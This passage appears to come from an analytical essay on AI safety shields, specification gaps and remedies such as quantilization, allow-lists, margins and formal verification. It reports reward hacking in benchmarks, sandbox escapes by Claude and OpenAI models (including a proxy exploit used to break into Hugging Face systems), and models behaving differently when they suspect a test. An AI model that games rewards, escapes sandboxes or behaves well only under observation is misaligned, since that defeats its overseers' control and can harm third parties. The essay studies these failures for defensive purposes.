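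How demanding the requirement is depends on what an agent with an arbitrary goal could do behind the shield. The tank's agent controls only one valve, so as long as the model is correct, the worst the agent can do is waste energy or keep the tank nearly full or nearly empty. V̄ is then close to V₀, which leaves little or no room for a catastrophe as Marklund and colleagues define it. An agent with a command line and an internet connection could do far more damage, so V̄ might be far below V₀.

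This suggests that engineers could usefully ask what would happen if a highly capable agent behind their shield pursued a random goal. If the outcome would be tolerable, mistakes in the agent's actual objective are much less worrying. This test does not cover goals directly opposed to what people want, which could have worse results than a random one.

### Sudden changes in stronger agents

Experiments had already shown that capability can make a flawed objective more harmful. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations, covering road traffic, COVID response, blood-glucose control and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They also measured a true reward that the agents never received. As the models grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those five, it fell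 suddenly at a certain model size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a few cars joining a motorway. Its reward was the average speed of all the cars, although the true aim was to reduce the average journey time. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars on the motorway, which outnumbered them, never had to slow down. Average speed went up, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. A shield against collisions would have permitted this, because a parked car doesn't hit anyone, and testing the shield with smaller models would not have revealed the problem.

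Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways, which roughly match the three changes described earlier. When they gave a traffic agent finer control over acceleration, and so more options, the reward it was trained on stayed about the same but the true reward fell. When more COVID testing gave another agent better information, the true reward fell slightly. In *Riverraid*, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

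For four of the nine flawed rewards, larger models did no harm. In one, the *Riverraid* agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger models flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points.

Later results for language models do not show exploitation rising steadily with capability. In Thaman's benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of the 13 models, at 88.5%, and no recorded exploits. OpenAI's o3 succeeded almost as often, at 87.9%, but had an exploit rate of 11.8%. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation was about 0.26, which could easily be chance with so few models.

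Training seems to have mattered more. OpenAI's four reasoning models, whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning, had exploit rates of 6.8% to 11.8%, compared with 0.9% for its GPT-4o. Anthropic's rate fell from 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero for the later Sonnet 4.5.

Thaman found one abrupt change, but it came with longer tasks, not stronger models. Exploitation rose sharply when a chain of tasks reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that the agent could not check for itself, because the benchmark scored it on hidden data. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

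### Finding a gap and using it

An agent's *ability* to find a gap is different from its *tendency* to use one. If a is the probability that the agent finds a harmful gap and t is the probability that it uses a gap it has found, then:

chance of harm = a × t

The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument takes t to be 1 whenever using the gap would raise the agent's score. The best argument against it is that t may fall as agents become more capable. An agent clever enough to see that cocaine evades a rule against heroin is also clever enough to see why the rule exists. It can treat the rule as evidence of what its designers want, and recognize a gap in it as their mistake. A conscientious employee who finds the company safe open doesn't take the money just because the written policy mentions only locked safes. If agents reasoned this way, growing capability would make up for the specification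 gap, because they would respect limits that the engineers forgot to write down, including some that could not have been expressed in temporal logic.

An agent can understand a rule without being motivated to follow it, so the argument depends on whether developers can train the motivation too. Recent Claude models provide some evidence that they can.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in deliberately weakened *sandboxes* (isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%.

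The newer model is at least as good at finding weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. An engineer at Mozilla told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 made roughly twice as many discoveries as Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

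If the sandbox figures reflected the models' tendencies in real use, t would have fallen by a factor of about 12.6. The chance of harm would then increase only if ability rose by more than that factor, which is impossible if Mythos 5 could already find more than about 8% of the gaps. But a stronger model can do more damage with each gap it uses, so the expected harm could still rise.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models *will* do, rather than what they can do. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something useful just outside. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, the evaluation has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some task descriptions add urgency, but none tell the model to leave the sandbox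 or authorize it to use what is outside.

Siren counts attempts to reach outside the sandbox separately from unjustified use of what the model finds there. Unjustified use fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but only about 2% to 8% of those cases can have ended in unjustified use. The weakened sandboxes often failed to contain the models, so most of the remaining safety came from the models' own restraint.

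When the instructions described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. For the newest models, they fell to about 2% or less. This supports the idea that these models will stay within a boundary if the instructions state it. However, 杨 reports that Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models behave better. Training on examples and tasks that involve boundaries may have contributed. Without a firmer explanation, it is hard to predict whether the next model will stay within its limits as reliably.

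### Could suspicion of a test explain the improvement?

A model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic also examined the models' internal states during automated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

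A rough calculation shows how much suspicion of being tested could matter. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios too, and never resorted to outside use when it did. Its overall rate of 3.1% would then imply a rate of 3.1 / 0.57, or about 5.4%, in the other 57% of scenarios, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. For suspicion to account for the whole improvement, Mythos 5.2 would have to have suspected a test and avoided outside use because of it in about 92% of scenarios, even if suspicion had no effect on Mythos 5.

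Suspicion on that scale is possible. The audits used different scenarios, and a weak sandbox with bait just outside it may look more like a test than an ordinary conversation does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also acknowledges that models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is therefore good evidence that the tendency to use gaps can drop while ability rises, but weaker evidence of how low that tendency is outside tests.

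Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had told the models that their environment was a simulation. A model that believes its environment isn't real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. If so, tests would overstate the danger in ordinary use.

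## Designs meant to make the next-best plan harmless

Engineers have proposed several ways to make an optimizer's best permitted plan harmless. Most target only one step of the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument.

### Listing what the agent may do

Arbital recommends that AIs choose among plans that people have actively approved, instead of among every conceivable plan that isn't banned. A plan that nobody foresaw stays blocked until somebody approves it. If the AI in the happiness story could only organize files, tell jokes and take out the garbage, it couldn't give anyone drugs, no matter how much it learned about them.

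Security engineers follow the same principle when they deny a program all access except what its task requires. Krentsel and colleagues recommend this for AI agents that write software, and Thaman's benchmark offers some evidence for it, since agents that saw only the files they needed used fewer exploits. But the list also blocks harmless ideas that nobody foresaw, and such ideas are often the reason for using a capable agent.

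An agent may still assemble a harmful plan from approved actions. Suppose a company lets its agent pay refunds of less than $100 and wants a person to approve anything larger. An agent rewarded for satisfied customers can settle a $1,000 claim with eleven small refunds. Each refund is allowed, but the company wanted to control the total. Engineers can easily review 20 approved actions, but not the roughly 10 trillion ten-action sequences they can form. A shield does better than a list of approved actions alone because it computes where sequences lead, though only within its specification and model.

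Approved actions also depend on components that may have flaws. Krentsel and colleagues describe a July 2026 test of hacking ability in which an OpenAI model was supposed to stay inside a sandbox. The designers had provided a proxy server for fetching software packages. The model exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions.

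### Moving the limit inward

If an agent settles exactly at a limit, engineers can prevent harm by setting that limit at a safe level. The car in the earlier example endangers people at speeds above 30, but it drives at 50 because the rule allows it. Lowering the limit to 40 would still leave the car driving dangerously. Lowering it to 30 would solve the problem, even though the agent would optimize as hard as before.

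For a small margin, the multiplier λ gives how much the objective falls per unit of margin, which for the car is one unit of speed. But a margin protects people only from errors in the quantity that the rule limits, so no speed margin stops the car from driving along a pavement at 30.

Margins can also protect against errors in the environment model. Corsi and colleagues built a shield for a simulated robot that moves at most 0.04 units per step. The shield allows for unknown disturbances of up to 0.01 units in each direction at every step. The shielded robot never hit an obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck, which Corsi and colleagues call a known issue in shielding. They do not report how often this happened. The shield is cautious partly because it divides the world into grid cells and allows for everything that could happen from anywhere in a cell. Smaller cells made it less restrictive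 but increased the preparation time from 3 minutes to about 19.

Engineers can go further and shield against a set of possible models, permitting an action only if it is safe in all of them. A simple case is allowing for a higher inflow into the hot-water tank, which means the household can't use some of the tank's capacity.

Enlarging the set of models eventually makes a shield impossible. Suppose the engineers include a model in which the mains supply fails and no water enters even when the valve is open. A household that keeps drawing water will then empty the tank whatever the agent does, so the winning region is empty. To get a shield, the engineers have to either leave this model out, which reopens the model gap, or weaken the rule.

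### Searching less hard

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself through *quantilization*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The method starts from a *base distribution*, a set of actions weighted by how likely a trusted source, such as a careful person, would be to choose each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random according to the original weights. With q = 1, the agent imitates the trusted source. As q approaches zero, it acts more like an ordinary maximizer restricted to actions the source might take.

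Discarding everything below the top fraction q and rescaling the rest multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under quantilization, then:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If every action's harm is measured as zero or more, the agent's expected harm is also at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The bound holds for any such measure of harm, including one that nobody thought to write down, so quantilization could help with the specification gap.

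In the earlier example of a thousand plans, a shield permits 902 plans, and the two highest-scoring ones are harmful. Suppose the base distribution gives each permitted plan the same weight, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100:

| How the agent chooses | Average score | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any permitted plan at random | 50 | 0.2% |
| From the top half | 75 | 0.4% |
| From the top 10% | 95 | 2.2% |
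| From the top 1% | 99.5 | 22% |
| The best plan | 100 | 100% |

Choosing from the top 10% captures most of the available reward but carries ten times the risk of a random choice. This is the worst case for the quantilizer because both harmful plans have the highest scores. If they scored no better than average, choosing from the top 10% would avoid them.

A smaller search often loses little quality in other settings too. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies how to choose the best of N answers from a language model, and proposes lowering the scores of answers that look atypical. In its mathematical model, true quality follows a bell curve, and even with a perfect judge the gain in quality grows only roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N). The best of 100 answers is about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 better.

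### When quantilization helps

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when the bound is useful. He splits true performance into the reward U that the designers wrote down and a hidden part I that they left out. Suppose that the trusted demonstrations lose at most k on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part can only be harmful, the quantilizer's true performance is at least:

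(average U) − k/q

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss could rise from 1 to 10. Quantilizing is then sure to beat imitation only if it raises the average of U by more than 9.

The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be very good. Suppose half of a doctor's usual treatments have a serious side effect that nobody measures, and the other half have an equally large hidden benefit. The doctor's average hidden loss is zero. But if the harmful half scores better on the measured outcome, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only harmful treatments. Carey proves that only pure imitation has any guarantee when hidden effects have no limit in either direction.

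The essay *when to use quantilization* turns this into practical conditions. It has to be enough for the AI to do somewhat better than a person, and the person has to convey everything important through the reward or the demonstrations. The AI must not make rare but enormous benefits less frequent. The reward must also rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation.

Carey tested quantilization on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, so an ordinary optimizer learned to fall over. In another, an optimizer playing video pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory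 offered a guarantee.

So these experiments are good evidence that quantilization avoids the worst results of optimization, but weak evidence that it improves on copying people. A small q also leaves few examples to learn from. Carey had 380 recordings of pinball, so the top 1% was about four recordings.

### Where the bound stops protecting

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This happens because the factor 1/q applies again at every decision. Suppose a disaster takes six steps in a row, and a trusted person would take each step one time in ten. The person would cause the disaster one time in a million, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could take each step every time and so always cause it. Engineers can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans, so that the factor applies only once, but then they need a trusted distribution over those plans.

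*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from. It also cautions that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Another worry is that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the systems it builds quantilize too. MIRI answers that building a maximizer may be so unusual in the base distribution that the agent would rarely do it. That answer is less convincing now that programmers routinely hand tasks to AI agents, because an agent that imitates programmers may do the same.

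Developers often use a learned imitation of people as the base distribution. In language model training, this is usually a *base model* that predicts text, and a penalty discourages the trained model from drifting too far from it. The penalty uses *KL divergence*, which measures how strongly the trained model's behaviour would reveal that it is not the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the base model is a learned imitation, such a penalty may give little protection in new situations.

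A well-calibrated imitator has to be uncertain about what a person would do in situations it has never seen. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then take the action as often as 1 time in 10. Under the KL penalty, taking it every time would produce about 10 bits of divergence, and an agent allowed that much could use it all on this one action.

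Cohen and colleagues prove that, after a simple event with no precedent, an agent can get nearly the highest possible reward with a limited amount of divergence. That amount depends on how short a program could describe the goal, the event and one further number, not on how cautious the people were. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly. They found a similar effect, bad but not catastrophic, when they trained a language model against an imperfect reward. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which solves the problem in theory, but nobody can yet compute one for a realistic system.

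*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining limits on drift with a more reliable reward, because weaker optimization doesn't fix a bad reward. Nor does it fix a shield with gaps. Quantilization makes an agent less likely to choose a harmful action the shield fails to block, but that action remains available.

### Teaching the purpose of a rule

Stuart Armstrong suggests treating patches as evidence of what people want. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and breaks a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owners keep adding patches until they cover even black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong wants the robot to infer what the patches have in common and avoid breaking any vase.

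Inferring a general rule from the patches addresses the specification gap directly, because a plan that no patch explicitly forbids can still break the inferred rule. Armstrong points out that even the first patch requires some learning, since the robot has to recognize white vases in any room and any light. He hopes that a varied enough set of patches would also lead an AI to restrictions that nobody wrote, such as not imprisoning small children. He asks whether an AI could learn this much without also learning to manipulate the people who write the patches.

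In a reply, one reader argues that modern neural networks generalize well to new examples. The reader adds that a rule with a loophole, such as "don't break white vases", is more complicated than "don't break vases", so a learner biased toward simple rules should learn the one without the loophole. Another commenter answers that the bad rule is sometimes simpler. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button, and an AI that learned this would try to control the button. A third reader doubts that competent engineers would write patches as narrow as Armstrong's, but Armstrong replies that he chose them only to illustrate the problem.

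An AI that correctly infers a rule's purpose must also act on that purpose. In the simulated regulations that Liu, Mou and colleagues studied, the model received every patch but kept finding loopholes, because respecting the patches' purpose would have lowered its score.

Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. It replaces a list of separate principles with an explanation of why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic worries that a model trained on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations, may learn a broader and worse lesson, such as that protecting itself matters more than helping people.

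Claude's constitution keeps some firm rules for especially dangerous cases, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These rules restrict Claude's own actions. Claude must never help with an attack using such weapons, but it has no duty to prevent every attack by others, so it can always satisfy all the firm rules at once by refusing. This avoids the problem with the rule "nobody takes heroin", which people can break without the AI's involvement. The firm rules apply in clear cases, and Claude uses its judgement in uncertain ones.

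In this combination, reasons can cover cases that the rules omit, while firm rules are harder to wear down with clever arguments. Unlike a shield, both depend on training having produced the intended motivation. The low rate of sandbox violations in recent Claude models is encouraging, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from explaining reasons.

Engineers can't easily give a shield the same flexibility. They could replace its written specification with a learned judge of what people would accept, but a strong optimizer would tend to find the judge's mistakes.

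### Correcting the rule before the damage is done

The severe losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems arise when a robot optimizes the same incomplete objective forever. They also study a version in which a person checks the world at regular intervals and can keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off.

Without further assumptions, the safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Before the first check, it might destroy an enormous amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in something the objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as it needs to. The person can then guarantee an improvement by choosing the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. This guarantee holds only near the current state, so the robot must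 not move too far between checks:

(robot's speed) × (time between checks) ≤ (distance over which improvement is guaranteed)

The content recommendation example shows how much speed matters. As the system raises revenue and engagement from 3 each, total utility climbs from 18 to 20, so the designers are right to ask for more of both at first. But total utility falls below 18 once revenue and engagement each pass about 6.7.

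If the system raises each of them by 0.1 a day, it takes 37 days to reach that point. At a review after 30 days, the total would be 19.5, and the designers could change the objective. A system ten times as fast would pass 6.7 in less than four days. By the first review, it would have driven diversity and well-being to zero. A review schedule that works for one agent may therefore be too slow for a more capable successor.

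Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that frequently revising the robot's objective leads to the best possible state if the robot leaves every attribute outside its current objective unchanged. Both versions work only if the robot lets people change its objective.

### Shields that change at run time

Corsi and colleagues built a shield whose specification can change as a robot moves and new obstacles come into view. With the coarsest grid, the visible area has 400 cells, so preparing a separate shield for every arrangement of obstacles would mean computing 2⁴⁰⁰ of them. Instead, for each cell, their program prepares one shield for an obstacle there. At run time it permits only the actions that all the relevant shields permit, then removes any that lead to a dead end.

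If the new shield offers no safe action from the robot's current position, the old one stays in force until a later shield can take over. Every shield therefore treats the area beyond the robot's view as full of obstacles. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, while the robot in the model makes a decision every tenth of a second. The delay need not be dangerous, because the old shield still keeps the robot within an area known to be clear.

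That reasoning assumes obstacles never move, so a pedestrian could break the guarantee. In addition, the shield can adapt only to specifications its designers prepared for. It can adjust to the location of a wall, but it cannot detect that people object to the robot blocking a doorway.

### Learning from deployment

People have to change the specification to fix omissions of that kind. Krentsel and colleagues propose a loop that starts when someone finds unacceptable behaviour. The team preserves the evidence, works out whether the program, the requirements, the model, the tests or a safeguard was at fault, and corrects it. Developers then release a new version gradually. For the database that recalculated its data instead of storing it, they would improve the tests, add the missing requirement and monitor whether the database returns what users wrote.

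Monitoring the model's assumptions can reveal a gap before it does harm. In the tank, a flow meter could check that the inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second. If the pressure rose on a night when the agent opened the valve with 60 litres in the tank, the meter would record 3 litres per second and nothing would spill. The engineers could then lower the highest level at which the agent may open the valve from 93 litres to 90. If the tank was already at 93 litres on the first high-pressure night, the warning would come too late to prevent a spill unless the engineers had also allowed an emergency shut-off in less than three seconds.

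Gradual release limits the damage from gaps that monitoring misses, but it can't reliably find rare ones. If a harmful failure happens once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of showing no failures. The engineers would then learn of the problem only when it harmed someone after full release. That may be acceptable for a mistaken refund, which the company can reverse, but not for a death. Krentsel and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval for irreversible actions, and limiting an agent to reversible actions while nobody is available to answer an open question. This works only if people can tell in advance which actions are irreversible.

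Revision can also turn into the patching that Yudkowsky criticizes. Krentsel and colleagues want each failure to produce a general lesson instead of a fix for one case, but they acknowledge that this is hard. The expert systems of early AI stored human judgement as rules, which became inconsistent and difficult to maintain as they multiplied. A lesson can also go out of date. For example, a rule that doubles the waiting time for a slow web service should disappear once somebody fixes the service.

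### The case for keeping a shield fixed

If engineers loosen a rule whenever it seems too strict, an agent may benefit from making it seem too strict. A shield whose specification nobody can change while the agent runs removes this incentive, though the agent might still try to influence the next version.

Corsi and colleagues also argue that shields are practical. A shield doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings, so it works even if another company built the agent and keeps its design secret. The shield's model can also be small and conservative. The robot's shield tracks only two coordinates and a direction, however complicated the controller is, and checking a model this small is far easier than verifying a large neural network.

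These arguments are strongest for critical properties that engineers can define with a few measurable quantities, such as a water level or the distance to a wall. In such cases, the other designs in this section can work alongside the shield. For example, an agent that understands the purpose of its rules can avoid harms the specification omits, while the shield enforces the most important limits even if that understanding fails.

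*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues published in 2024, extends this approach to much more capable systems. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of giving an absolute guarantee. They want AI systems to help build the models and proofs, since people alone could not build them at the necessary scale.

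Andrew Dickson replied the same year in the LessWrong essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model in enough detail. For instance, proving that a new molecule will not harm people would require a model of human biology far beyond anything available. Krentsel and colleagues add that engineers often formalize only part of a problem to keep the proof manageable, so a valid proof can give people confidence in the wrong requirement.

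Progress since 2024 has helped most with the verifier. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries suggest that the effort needed to prove things is becoming a smaller obstacle. They do much less to address Dickson's main objection, which concerns the world model. The proposal is more convincing for systems with a narrow range of possible effects, such as a controller for a single machine, than for an agent with unrestricted internet access.

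Bengio, Cohen and colleagues addressed uncertainty about the model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also from 2024. They consider many hypotheses about the world instead of relying on one model, and look for a cautious hypothesis that is still plausible given the evidence. A safety filter could then reject an action if that hypothesis predicts too much risk.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tank's water pressure is high tonight. With 93 litres in the tank and nobody drawing water, opening the valve is safe at normal pressure but certain to cause a flood at high pressure. The average risk of a flood is 5%, which a filter might accept. A cautious filter that treated high pressure as plausible would use the 100% risk instead and keep the valve shut. It would lose some hot water on most nights, and it would still fail if none of its hypotheses included high pressure.
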